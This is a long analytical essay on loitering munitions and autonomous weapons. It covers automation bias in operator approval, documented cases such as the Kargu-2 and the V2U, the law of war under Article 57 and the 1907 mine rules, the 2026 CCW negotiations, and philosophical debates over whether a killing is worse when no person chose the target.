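The risk also depends on the target. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked bombers at several Russian airfields with small drones hidden in lorries. The service said that some drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route using artificial intelligence, and detonated when they reached their designated targets. Parked bombers cannot surrender, seldom move at short notice, and are hard to mistake for other objects. If planners had assigned each drone a particular aircraft, they made a separate decision for each strike,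 although the service's brief account doesn't show whether the software could have picked a neighbouring bomber instead.

### The software proposes and a person approves

Most makers of loitering munitions advertise an arrangement in which the software marks a suspected target on the operator's screen and the operator approves or refuses the strike. Formally, a person decides on every strike, but the value of that decision depends on whether the person has grounds for refusing. Psychologists call uncritical trust in a machine's output automation bias, and experiments have produced it in people who were not under fire. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to watch reliable gauges in a simulated flight task. Some also had a computer aid, which they knew to be imperfect. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of events, while those with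 it responded to only 59 per cent of the events it failed to point out. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two times in three. The students were not trained operators and nobody's life was at stake, so the exact rates would not carry over to a battlefield.

The same thing happened to soldiers in the Iraq war. On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both of its crew. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile diving at the battery. The soldiers had about a minute to decide. Because part of their communications equipment was still in transit, they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have made them doubt the classification. They approved the shot, but almost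 all their information came from the system whose output they were supposed to be checking.

Bode and Watts argue that operators of loitering munitions may trust the system's output uncritically under stress, and that in some situations they will lack the awareness to doubt the targets it suggests. They warn that human control may then become "more nominal than meaningful". Training might address the first problem by teaching operators to be suspicious, but it cannot give them information that is not on their screens. Even a conscientious operator who has only a grainy image and the word "tank" can do little except agree.

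Bode and Watts draw this from research on automation generally and from the way manufacturers describe their weapons. They did not observe operators approving strikes, and they say only what "may" happen. Some operators surely reject bad suggestions. An army could measure this by recording how often its operators refuse a proposed target and why, and by occasionally inserting a false target in training. If operators approve nearly everything, the false targets would help show whether the software is excellent or the approval is a formality.

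The number of targets that software proposes also matters. Ukraine's defence ministry has said that its Avengers software, which scans video from drones and fixed cameras, identifies about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, an average of about 71 an hour. Avengers supports surveillance, many people share the work, and most sightings don't lead to a strike. But one person approving targets at that rate would have less than a minute for each, about as long as the Patriot crew had.

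A person's approval therefore counts as a decision about each strike only if they know something about the target besides the software's label and have time to use it. A second drone's view, a report from infantry or a clear picture would be enough.

### The software finds and attacks within an area

Like the Harpy, a munition that searches an area for vehicles or people and attacks what it finds operates without a human decision on each strike. But the appearance of a vehicle or person is much less distinctive than a radar signal.

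Claims of autonomous attacks in Ukraine are hard to confirm. In October 2023 the makers of the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone, told New Scientist that it had already attacked Russian forces without human involvement, on a small scale. They advertised that it could recognise 64 types of military object. The company had a commercial interest in making these claims, and nobody has independently verified the attacks.

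The best-documented Russian candidate for autonomous target selection is the V2U, a small winged drone that Ukrainian military intelligence described in June 2025 after examining captured examples. Its analysts reported that the drone had a powerful commercial processor and navigated by comparing the ground below with stored images, and said its main feature was the ability to find and select targets by itself. The hardware is consistent with that claim, but some examples reportedly carried a mobile-phone modem, through which a person could have watched or intervened, and the description came from the military that the drones were attacking. Russia has probably been testing autonomous target selection in combat, but how often it has worked, and with how much supervision, is much less certain. A few months earlier, Bondar found that Ukraine's systems were partly autonomous and that people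 still decided whether to strike.

Many more weapons may have the capability without anyone admitting to its use. Bode and Watts call this a latent capability. The designers appear to have built in sensor-based targeting without human assessment, while the makers say that an operator must authorise the strike. Bode and Watts quote Wahid Nawabi, chief executive of the company that makes the Switchblade, as saying that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today". They worry that armies will eventually use the capability they already have if it seems to offer an advantage and no specific treaty forbids it.

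A weapon's ability to attack without human approval does not show that an army uses it that way, just as we judge soldiers by whether they shoot prisoners, not by whether their rifles could. Removing the approval step would be less obvious than shooting a prisoner, though, because it might need only a change of settings and leave the weapon looking the same. Jamming also constantly tempts commanders to remove that step. A commander whose operators keep losing their picture has already accepted software that finishes an attack for them, and software that starts one would solve the same problem at a greater distance. This makes Bode and Watts's prediction plausible, but it is not evidence that any particular army has made the change.

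An autonomous mode that nobody has switched on is more alarming in a weapon designed to find people in a town than in one designed to hunt radars. Bode and Watts found that 14 of the 24 munitions in their catalogue had target profiles for attacking people, and that manufacturers advertised 18 for use in populated areas.

### Why outsiders can rarely tell

"The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," Kallenborn told The Verge. A witness on the ground sees a small aircraft dive and explode in both cases.

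Wreckage, as with the Harop, mostly shows what a weapon could have done. A processor fast enough to recognise vehicles may have been used only to steer towards a vehicle that a pilot had marked, or to navigate by comparing the ground with a map. A working radio receiver shows that an operator could have controlled the drone, but the operator may have lost contact or never looked. The lack of any control link would be stronger evidence that nobody chose the target in flight, though a planner might have chosen it before launch.

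Video can also mislead. Armies publish the clips that suit them. A viewer who sees only the last ten seconds cannot tell whether the operator or the software put the box around a tank. If the recording ends in static, the viewer also doesn't know whether the drone hit the object in the box.

The people who do know have reasons not to be fully truthful. Manufacturers want buyers to think a weapon is highly capable and regulators to think it is under human control. Commanders may not want the enemy to learn that jamming doesn't work against a drone, or the public to learn that nobody approved a strike. Bode and Watts say that much of the public information about these weapons comes from a few sources, often connected with the manufacturers, and they urge states to release more about operators' control over them.

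With the right records, an investigator could often determine whether the operator or the munition chose the target. The ground station's log might show when the operator marked a target and when the link failed, and the munition's settings might show whether it could attack without a mark. The UN Panel published no such records about the Kargu-2.

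## What the law requires a person to decide

A strike is not unlawful just because the munition picked its own target, since no general treaty on the conduct of attacks states that a person must choose each target. The law does require people to verify targets, weigh civilian harm and sometimes call an attack off. Lawyers disagree about how many strikes one set of these decisions can cover.

### Suicide attacks, treachery and protected ships

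The law of war does not forbid a combatant to die in his own attack. A kamikaze pilot belonged to Japan's armed forces, flew an aircraft with Japanese markings and aimed at enemy warships. Crashing into a warship was therefore as lawful as dive-bombing it and flying home.

The law limits deception. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbade soldiers "to kill or wound treacherously", and Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines the modern form of this offence, called perfidy. An attacker commits perfidy by killing, injuring or capturing an enemy after deliberately inviting him to trust in a legal protection, for example by pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian. Camouflage, decoys and false information remain lawful ruses. Kamikaze pilots sometimes followed American aircraft back to their carriers to avoid detection.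 This was a lawful ruse because a radar operator who mistook the plane for a friendly one was not relying on a legal protection.

The bombing of the American destroyer *Cole* in Aden harbour in October 2000 was also a suicide attack on a warship. Two men brought a small boat full of explosives alongside and detonated it, killing themselves and 17 sailors. American military prosecutors later charged the alleged organiser, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, with perfidy, because the bombers had posed as harmless civilians. They could have brought the same charge if the two men had escaped the blast. (Lawyers dispute whether an armed conflict existed at the time, and the law of war applies only if one did.) The rule also applies to uncrewed weapons. An army would commit perfidy if it disguised a loitering munition as a medical aircraft to kill enemy soldiers.

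Some targets are off limits even to an attacker who comes openly. Another Hague convention of 1907 required warring states to respect each other's marked and announced hospital ships, unless those ships were used to cause harm. It seems very likely that the pilot who attacked the *Comfort* recognised the ship, and if he did, the attack was unlawful under that rule.

### What counts as an attack

States adopted Additional Protocol I 32 years after the last kamikaze attack, so applying it to the pilots serves only to compare the cases. Even today, its detailed rules would not fully cover a strike on a ship. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", but limits the detailed rules to fighting that may affect civilians on land and to attacks from the sea or air on land targets. For operations at sea, Article 57 requires only "all reasonable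 precautions" to avoid civilian losses. The San Remo Manual of 1994, an unofficial restatement of the law of naval war, covers much of what is missing by setting duties for anyone who plans, decides upon or executes an attack.

The definition in Article 49 covers both a single rifle shot and a raid by a hundred bombers. It sets no limit on how long an attack may last, how much ground it may cover or how many things it may hit. It is also unclear when an attack begins if the weapon waits. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the Protocol reports a general feeling among experts that a mine counts as an attack once it directly endangers somebody. By analogy, an attack with a Harpy, the Israeli munition that homes in on radars, might begin when it reaches its target area and starts searching for signals, hours after its crew made their last decision.

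### What Article 57 asks of people

Article 57 addresses most of its duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and they must not launch an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive relative to the military advantage. The article does not specify who must cancel or suspend an attack if "it becomes apparent" that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive.

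| Duty in Article 57 | Kamikaze attack on a ship, judged by the same standard | Harpy searching for radars |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the target | The commander has reports of enemy warships, and the pilot sees the ship | The crew check the target profile and the area, but nobody sees the radar |
| Choose means that reduce civilian harm | The commander picks the waters and the hour, and the pilot picks the ship | The crew pick the signals, the area and the duration, or a different weapon |
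| Refrain if the harm would be excessive | The question rarely arises among warships far from shore | The crew must estimate the harm around any radar the munition might find |
| Cancel if something proves wrong | The pilot can turn away until the last moments of the dive | Nobody can, once the basic model is in flight |

States have disagreed about whom the phrase "those who decide" covers. When Switzerland ratified the Protocol, it declared that these duties bound only officers commanding a battalion or larger unit, though it later withdrew the declaration. That limit would have left a kamikaze pilot with no duty of his own under this part of the article. Without it, a pilot who chooses which ship to hit has plainly decided upon an attack.

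Britain declared in 1998 that the duty to cancel an attack applies only to people with the authority and practical possibility to do so. This limit is sensible for a gunner whose shell is already in the air. It is more troubling for a munition that flies for nine hours out of anyone's reach, because an army could escape the duty by buying weapons it cannot recall.

The duty to choose the means of attack carefully partly closes this loophole. Suppose a commander could send either a Harpy or a Harop, a related munition whose operator inspects the target through a camera. If the Harop would do the job equally well with less danger to civilians, and using it is feasible, Article 57 seems to require the commander to use it. A commander facing heavy jamming, or with no Harops left, might still lawfully choose the Harpy. The law could therefore require a person to look at the target in some attacks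 but not all.

### Whether one decision can cover several strikes

People who argue that commanders can meet these duties at launch can point to the words "plan" and "launch" in Article 57, since both describe things people do beforehand. They can also cite another British declaration of 1998, similar to those of several NATO allies, which states that military advantage means the advantage expected from "the attack considered as a whole", not only from isolated parts of it. An attack with parts can presumably include more than one strike.

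Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, both military lawyers, defended this position in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013). They argued that a person who sends out an autonomous weapon has decided on the attack and must take the precautions, and that people could set cautious limits on civilian harm in advance for particular kinds of target. *Warfare* (2026), a short encyclopedia-style entry, makes a similar point with a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a set area. The gun selects its targets, but the commander who decided to switch it on is a better candidate for blame than the gun.

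Several governments argued along these lines in September 2026, when an expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva. The CCW is a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript, Israel told the group that people might exercise judgement through a system's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Britain read Article 57 as requiring judgements about expected effects and advantage, which armed forces then carry out through "measures of control". Singapore objected to a proposal that people remain able to put their judgement into effect throughout a weapon's operation, saying that an air-defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat,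 too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully.

The best textual support for requiring a judgement about each target is Article 51 of the same Protocol, which forbids attacks that are not directed at "a specific military objective" and bombardments that treat clearly separate military objectives in a town as one. On this view, a munition that may hit any matching radar in a province is directed at a description, and the crew cannot verify or weigh a target that they don't know exists. The duty to cancel an attack also supports this view, because a fact can become apparent only to someone able to learn it.

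The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that the law of war implicitly requires human judgement before anyone uses lethal force, so people should not delegate the decision to a machine. Bangladesh came close to this position at the 2026 talks. It wanted human judgement to remain meaningful "in relation to the circumstances in which force is applied", and warned that indirect control could become remote or merely procedural. Bode and Watts's proposal that a human assess each targeting decision in real time would have much the same effect, but they offer it as a rule that states should adopt.

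Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British disarmament group, took a narrower position in 2016. He accepted that one attack can involve force against several objects, such as the vehicles in a column, but held that a weapon must not go from one attack to the next without a person applying the law again. He feared that without this limit, armies could stretch the meaning of "attack" until a single decision covered a whole campaign.

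In a hypothetical case, a commander sends ten munitions against ten radars that block a corridor for his aircraft. Nine stand in open desert, and the tenth stands beside a clinic, where he expects eight civilian deaths. If he weighs each strike alone, he compares the eight deaths with the value of destroying one radar. If he weighs the attack as a whole, he compares them with the value of opening the corridor, which may need all ten strikes. The second method may well be fair, provided he has also asked whether the tenth strike could wait until the clinic closes. But he can use it only because he knows about the clinic. If he had sent the munitions to search for unknown radars, he would not have known about the clinic, even if he treated all ten strikes as one attack.

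The launch view therefore seems right about the wording of Article 57, which doesn't make each strike a separate attack. But that doesn't mean one decision can cover any number of unknown targets. The people who launch must still know enough about everything the weapon may hit to verify that each target is lawful and to judge the harm around it. They can do this for warships in empty sea, but much less easily for lorries in a town, where lawful and unlawful targets may look identical. In some settings, having a person look at the target may be the only feasible way to comply.

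The Red Cross is the best-known critic of autonomous weapons among humanitarian organisations. Its delegate told the 2026 meeting that existing law requires people to control a weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack", but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. To control the effects, people must be able to anticipate, direct and limit them.

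### The rules of 1907 for mines and torpedoes

Governments faced an early version of the problem after the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Both navies had laid mines that exploded when a ship touched them, and some broke loose and drifted. China had stayed neutral, but its delegate told the 1907 Hague peace conference that such mines had killed five or six hundred of his countrymen in coastal and fishing boats.

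The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 regulated what happens after people lose control of a mine or torpedo, but it did not require anyone to look at a ship before a mine destroyed it. An unanchored contact mine had to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it lost control of it. An anchored mine had to become harmless as soon as it broke loose from its mooring, and a torpedo once it had missed its mark. States also had to take "every possible precaution" for peaceful shipping. If they stopped watching over a minefield, they had to announce the danger zone as soon as military needs allowed.

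An anchored mine could therefore lie in the water for weeks and then sink a ship that nobody had chosen. The drafters accepted this as long as the mine stayed where its users had put it. A similar rule today might require a loitering munition to ditch or disarm itself when it leaves its search area or loses contact with its crew for a set time. The one-hour limit itself would severely restrict a Harpy on a long search.

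The convention shows that as early as 1907 states could agree to regulate a weapon that nobody aims at a particular victim. They limited when and where it could be used rather than banning it outright. The convention is weaker evidence that such rules work. It forbade mining an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of intercepting merchant ships, so a navy could claim that it had another purpose as well. Its rules also applied only if every state in the war had joined, and navies laid mines in enormous numbers in both world wars.

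### What the Red Cross would add

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks existing law is not enough. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two additions to the draft governments were then discussing. One would forbid states to develop or use autonomous weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning those mines. The other would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

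The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of unlawfully killing civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. The ICRC also worries that police forces, armed groups or criminals would get hold of such weapons. For objects, it gives the example of a bus that carries troops for a time but returns to civilian service before the weapon strikes. A tank doesn't return to civilian use, so a decision to target tanks goes out of date less quickly.

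Under these proposals, an army could still send a Harpy to look for military radars in open country without a person deciding on each strike. A munition that used a camera to find and attack soldiers by itself would be illegal even if it never made a mistake. The ICRC would therefore require a person to choose the target when it is a human being, or an object such as the bus that is military only because of its use, purpose or location. This is a compromise, since a munition that recognises only tanks may still kill their crews.

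The ICRC presents both rules as additions to existing law. Governments that reject them can fairly reply that the rules are not in the treaties and so are not yet law. But the ICRC sees a risk that attacks on people will break existing rules, so a state that opposes the new ban would still have to explain how its weapon recognises a person who is surrendering.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

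In the United States, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the American government explained that the right level depends on the weapon, the setting and the task, and that judgement over the use of force is different from manual control of the weapon. It argued that a weapon that selects its own targets may in some cases carry out a commander's intention more accurately than one that a person steers.

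The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can strike without a human decision for each strike, and it provides for the military to build such weapons, so it does not require a person to decide on every strike. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits the commander intended, or else stop or request more input from an operator. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before the forces receive them.

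These requirements are policy, and the Pentagon can change or waive them without asking Congress. The 2023 version replaced one from 2012 and kept the phrase about human judgement. In 2026 the White House ordered a further update within 90 days, so the 2023 wording may change.

### The text of 4 September 2026

The CCW's expert group in Geneva had spent three years drafting "elements" of a possible international instrument, and it settled on a final text at the end of its last session. The official end date is Friday 4 September, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) dates the end to the early hours of the 5th. The two dates can both be right, because the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had proposed to "stop the clock" that evening, according to the United Nations. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists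 the final report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

The text does not require a person to decide on each strike. It begins by describing the weapons it covers. An earlier draft from December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), already described them as systems that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Before the text was adopted without a vote, the chair recorded how the group understood the final version of this paragraph. On that understanding, the attackers make the choice if they pick out a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation, but the system counts as an autonomous weapon if they give it only a category or class of targets and it determines which of them to hit.

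The chair added that a system's capability matters, whatever its designers meant it to do. Read literally, this might cover a Harop even when its operator picks every target, because the weapon also has an autonomous mode. But the sentence about targets that people have chosen may exclude a Harop used this way.

A rule that a person must choose each target would forbid almost everything that fits this description. The text instead requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that people use the weapons lawfully. Israel welcomed the change from "human judgment and control" in an earlier draft, because the old order might have suggested that somebody must control the system continuously while it operates. Canada explained that control can be direct or indirect and can come before or during an attack. Türkiye put on record that the text does not require "constant direct human control" in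 every phase and sets no new legal standard.

The draft also listed measures of control, such as limits on the types of target and on the area and time in which a weapon may operate. Canada did not regard these measures as cumulative obligations, while the ICRC insisted that all of them are necessary, even if their details vary. The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt also asked the group to restore a reference to the number of engagements. That number bears directly on how many strikes one decision may cover. A fixed maximum would have helped to answer Moyes's worry, although even a low one would permit several strikes after one decision.

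Human Rights Watch welcomed the text's restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law, and its statement that compliance requires human control and judgement. But it reported that Russia and the United States, among others, had weakened the draft. The final version no longer refers to ethical considerations, to design and development, or to whether a weapon's behaviour is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Cutting the reference to ethics removes an obvious place for the argument that a person ought to make the choice even where the law does not require it. Cutting the reference to predictability matters because people who decide only at launch need to know how the weapon will behave afterwards.

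The chair had made some earlier cuts himself to keep the group together. In the United Nations transcript for 3 September, he explains that he dropped one paragraph because several delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing duties. Austria said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other matters, and regretted losing it. Switzerland called the revised text a possible "landing zone" but warned against diluting it further.

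### The November conference

The expert group passed its text to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. At a preparatory meeting in September, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia welcomed the text but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or bans. It said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, that human control was important, and that each state should decide its form. It wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. China asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. Austria objected that another mandate for discussion would settle nothing, and called for negotiations on a binding protocol.

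The United States, like Russia, opposed new binding rules. Both countries said existing law is enough, according to a March 2026 Reuters report carried by ThePrint. They may disagree about what existing law means, since a government can hold that the law already forbids some uses of autonomous weapons and still oppose a treaty on them.

Four days before the conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Counts of the governments that support a treaty vary. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in September, including more than half of the CCW's parties (70 of 128). By the end of the conference, Stop Killer Robots put the number at more than 95, according to Anews, a Turkish news site.

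Votes in the UN General Assembly are weaker evidence of support for a binding treaty than they appear. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records 164 states in favour, 6 against and 7 abstaining. That resolution asked the CCW's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations", without specifying that the result must be binding. In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee approved another resolution, in which 163 states called for the negotiation of an instrument. A government can support such negotiations and still prefer a political declaration to a treaty.

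The CCW decides by consensus, so a majority was not enough. The talks ran through the last night and ended early on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site relaying The Guardian, reported that Russia had obstructed stricter limits and dragged out the talks, and that the United States had not supported binding rules. Ukraine, which is fighting with some of the weapons under discussion, was among the countries that supported or were willing to accept a protocol.

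The conference did agree that the expert group should spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of a "legally binding instrument is still open," Anews reported. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and repeated its call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

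Governments have not settled the number of engagements or the ban on targeting people, and the new mandate gives them two years to return to both. Treaty supporters could also take the negotiations to the General Assembly, where Russia and the United States could not block them alone. But the resulting treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and those whose armies are most likely to use these weapons could stay out.

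## Whether a killing is worse when no person chose the target

An attack can be lawful and still wrong the person it kills. Several philosophers and lawyers think a killing is wrong if no person chose the victim, even if autonomous weapons never hit a civilian. Two hypothetical cases can test their arguments. In the first, a kamikaze pilot off Okinawa sees a warship, thinks only "a ship", and dives into it, killing a sailor at one of the guns. In the second, a loitering munition kills the same sailor at the same gun. Its crew sent it to search that stretch of sea some hours earlier, with a ship's outline as its target profile, and it dives when its camera detects a matching shape. In both cases the ship is a lawful target and the sailor dies equally quickly.

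### Heyns and Asaro: someone has to consider the killing

Christof Heyns, a lawyer who reported to the United Nations on unlawful killings, thought that taking a life is too grave a decision for anything that cannot understand death. In his view, a machine cannot do the decision justice, however accurate it is, because it has no morality and no life to lose. He concluded that a human must "decide afresh" each time. He argued that leaving the decision to a machine treats the victim as "an object eligible for mechanized targeting" and takes away the victim's hope of mercy. Heller (2023) quotes these passages in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* to rebut them.

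In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Peter Asaro (2012) reaches a similar conclusion from the human rights to life and due process. Others may override a person's right to life only under limited conditions, and Asaro argues that a human being with a duty to make a considered and informed decision must establish that those conditions hold. He concludes that states and soldiers must not let an automated process start using lethal force unless a person has judged it legitimate "in each and every case". He would apply the same principle to police forces and border guards, and he suggests that similar arguments might cover automated evictions or refusals of health care.

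The pilot made a fresh decision in the sense that he looked at this ship and dived at it, but he hardly considered the killing. His final dive took about ten seconds, he thought of a ship and not of men, and he may never have seen the sailor. If Heyns requires somebody to weigh each victim's death, the pilot's attack fails almost as badly as the munition's. If a glance and the thought "enemy warship" are enough, the pilot's attack passes, but the munition's crew can say they had a similar thought before launch, when they decided that enemy warships in that area could be sunk. Unlike the crew, however, the pilot checked that judgement against the actual ship.

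Due process also fits policing better than war. A police officer may shoot only someone whose own conduct makes it necessary, so each case must be judged separately. A sailor is a lawful target because he serves on a warship, and no hearing would change that. Heyns was writing about law enforcement when he called such weapons an "affront to human dignity", according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018). Asaro extends the duty he argues for to war as well. It makes the most sense there when the target's status is in doubt, as with a bus or a man carrying something long and thin, and the least when nearly every ship in the area belongs to an invasion fleet.

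### Sparrow: respect for the enemy

The philosopher Robert Sparrow builds on Thomas Nagel's argument that the rules of war rest on respect for persons. Nagel held that whatever one person intentionally does to another must be "aimed at him as a subject", so that the victim could recognise himself as its object. Even enemies must therefore relate to each other as persons. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow adds that soldiers do this when they ask whether somebody is a combatant, because by asking they grant that he might have a right to be left alone. If a machine selects the target, it seems that nobody has asked, and that there is "no one who decides" whether the victim lives.

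The first sailor might well have recognised that somebody was attacking him, because he could see a plane with a man in it coming at him and was shooting back. The second sailor could tell only that somebody somewhere wanted ships like his sunk.

Sparrow then raises a serious objection to his own argument. A robot that isn't a moral agent is only a tool, and the officer who launches it is the killer, so the relationship Nagel requires could hold between her and the victims. She doesn't know who they are, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at distant coordinates. A person who lays a mine doesn't know either, and at that point it isn't yet determined who the victim will be. Sparrow concludes that ignorance of the victim's identity does not rule out respect.

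Sparrow therefore appeals to convention, arguing that whether an act is disrespectful depends partly on how people in a society understand it. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no suffering, yet almost everyone regards it as a crime because of the contempt it expresses. Sparrow thinks most people feel the same way about sending a robot to kill, and he cites a survey that found strong hostility to the idea. On this version of the argument, the officer does have a relationship with the second sailor, but a disrespectful one.

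Sparrow admits that this makes the case for a ban weaker than critics might like, though he still thinks it strong enough. But conventions change. If people got used to autonomous weapons, sending one would stop expressing contempt, and the second sailor would have no complaint that the first didn't also have. Sparrow could accept this, since he holds that the duty of respect is permanent and only what it requires changes. Heyns and Asaro, however, wanted to identify a wrong that would remain even if public attitudes changed.

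Sparrow's argument also may not cover the munition in the example. He defines autonomous weapons as complex enough that, even when they work perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what they will attack "and why". Although the munition's crew could not predict which ship it would hit, they could explain exactly why it hit the one it did.

### Acting for the right reasons

*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) makes two objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that moral judgement cannot be reduced to a list of rules, so a machine that follows rules will sometimes get a moral question wrong. Better software might reduce these errors. The second objection would apply even to a machine that always picked the right target.

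Purves and colleagues begin with a soldier who kills only lawful targets but does so because he hates their race. He breaks no rule about whom to attack, yet most people think something is wrong with his killings, and the just war tradition has long required a right intention. Acting for a reason involves something like believing that a fact counts in favour of the act. A machine has no such attitudes, so it cannot kill for the right reasons. Purves and colleagues conclude that this always counts against using a machine to kill, although other considerations may outweigh it.

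The pilot could have had a good reason, such as defending his country against an attacking fleet, or a poor one. Some pilots flew because they saw no way out, others dived on the nearest ship because fighters were behind them, and the pilot who hit the hospital ship *Comfort* may have wanted revenge. The sailor could therefore be sure only that a human attacker had reasons, not that they were good. The munition's crew also had reasons, and theirs may have been better.

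The three philosophers answer the point about the crew by imagining a sociopathic soldier who obeys every order and every rule of war but cannot care about the harm he does. His commanders may have excellent reasons for sending him, but a government that deliberately built an army of such men would trouble most people. If so, the commander's good reasons don't make up for the lack of such reasons in the one who kills.

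The comparison is weaker than it seems. Sociopaths surely make people uneasy partly because of what they might do when nobody is watching, and the example is supposed to exclude that. A sociopath also fails to respond to reasons that a human being ought to feel, and nobody blames a shell for that failure. The objection works only if the machine makes a choice of its own, which a shell does not. These philosophers mainly have in mind weapons more sophisticated than any in service when they wrote, though they think much of what they say applies to simpler ones. A munition that compares outlines seems more like the shell than the soldier.

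### Recognition, mercy and a human cause

Any value the pilot's decision had for the first sailor did not come from recognizing him as an individual, because the pilot saw a hull and some guns. He knew in a general way that ships have crews, but so did the people who launched the munition. Having a human cause does not distinguish the first death either, since people caused both. The pilot made his decision closer to the moment of death, but a few hours' difference seems a weak basis for a difference in dignity.

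Mercy, in the sense of sparing someone the law allows one to kill, is a more promising candidate. Michael Walzer tells of British soldiers at Anzio, in Italy, who during the Second World War saw a German soldier strolling in plain view, enjoying the spring weather. No rule required them to spare him, but after debating whether to kill him, they scared him off instead. A munition programmed to attack soldiers in that valley would have struck him.

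In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) argues from such cases that human agency in war includes the freedom not to carry out an order to kill, whether from pity or for some other reason. An autonomous weapon will carry out its program, and nobody can reconsider once it finds a victim. He concedes that an enemy soldier has no right to mercy, so refusing it does not wrong the soldier, and that long-range weapons had already removed most opportunities for it. He also concedes that, because mercy is not owed, saving enough lives could justify giving it up. Leveringhaus therefore thinks that defenders of autonomous weapons must justify the loss of human agency, but not that this loss rules the weapons out.

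Heller doubts that mercy is even desirable. The British soldiers' sergeant told them that they should have killed the German, who would now report where their trenches were. A soldier who spares an enemy cannot know what that enemy will do next, and an army whose soldiers often spared enemies would lose, which would be bad if it was fighting off an invader. This is a good argument against making mercy a policy, but it doesn't show that the men at Anzio did wrong, and their sergeant's objection was tactical.

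Kamikaze pilots offered sailors hardly any mercy. They had accepted their own deaths in order to hit a ship, and some dived on ships that were already burning. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whom Heller quotes, asks whether a terror bombing is less cruel because the plane's commander could in principle relent, if it is futile to hope that he will. That seems doubtful. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh says a victim may even suffer more from knowing that his killer could spare him and won't.

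The pilot could notice that something about this particular ship made it wrong to attack. Sparrow gives the example of a warship whose guns are wrecked, or which is holed below the waterline and needs every hand to stay afloat. Such a ship is no longer a threat or a legitimate target, but it may look the same as before on radar or an infrared camera. A person can often work out what has happened. This ability did little for a sailor on an undamaged destroyer, but it could have saved the patients on the *Comfort* if the pilot had been willing to use it.

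Heyns could reply that dignity does not depend on whether the decision helps the victim. A defendant who is certain to be convicted still has a right to a trial. The comparison is strong, but a trial is valuable partly because the defendant can answer the charge and be heard. The pilot gave the sailor no such chance. If any value remains, it lies only in the fact that a person made the choice, and Heyns's reply offers no further reason to value that.

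### Artillery, mines and targets with nobody inside

Soldiers have long killed people they did not individually select. Heller lists several tactics in which troops fire at an area and treat whatever is in it as hostile. For example, barrage fire fills a space with shells, and "reconnaissance by fire" targets a suspected position to make the enemy reveal himself. The crew of a B-52 bombing from 25,000 feet cannot see the faces of the people below. During the Cold War, the American CAPTOR mine sat in deep water and fired a torpedo at any Soviet submarine that came within range of its sonar. Heller argues that critics who accept these practices cannot condemn autonomous weapons for killing anonymously.

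Some of the weapons on his list are closer parallels than others. The Mark 46 torpedo homes in on any submarine within range, but a helicopter crew fires it after a sonar contact and so has a particular submarine in mind. A barrage also differs from a searching munition because the gunners choose a place and a time, and the shells land within minutes. The CAPTOR mine is a much closer parallel because the people who laid it made no decision about any one submarine.

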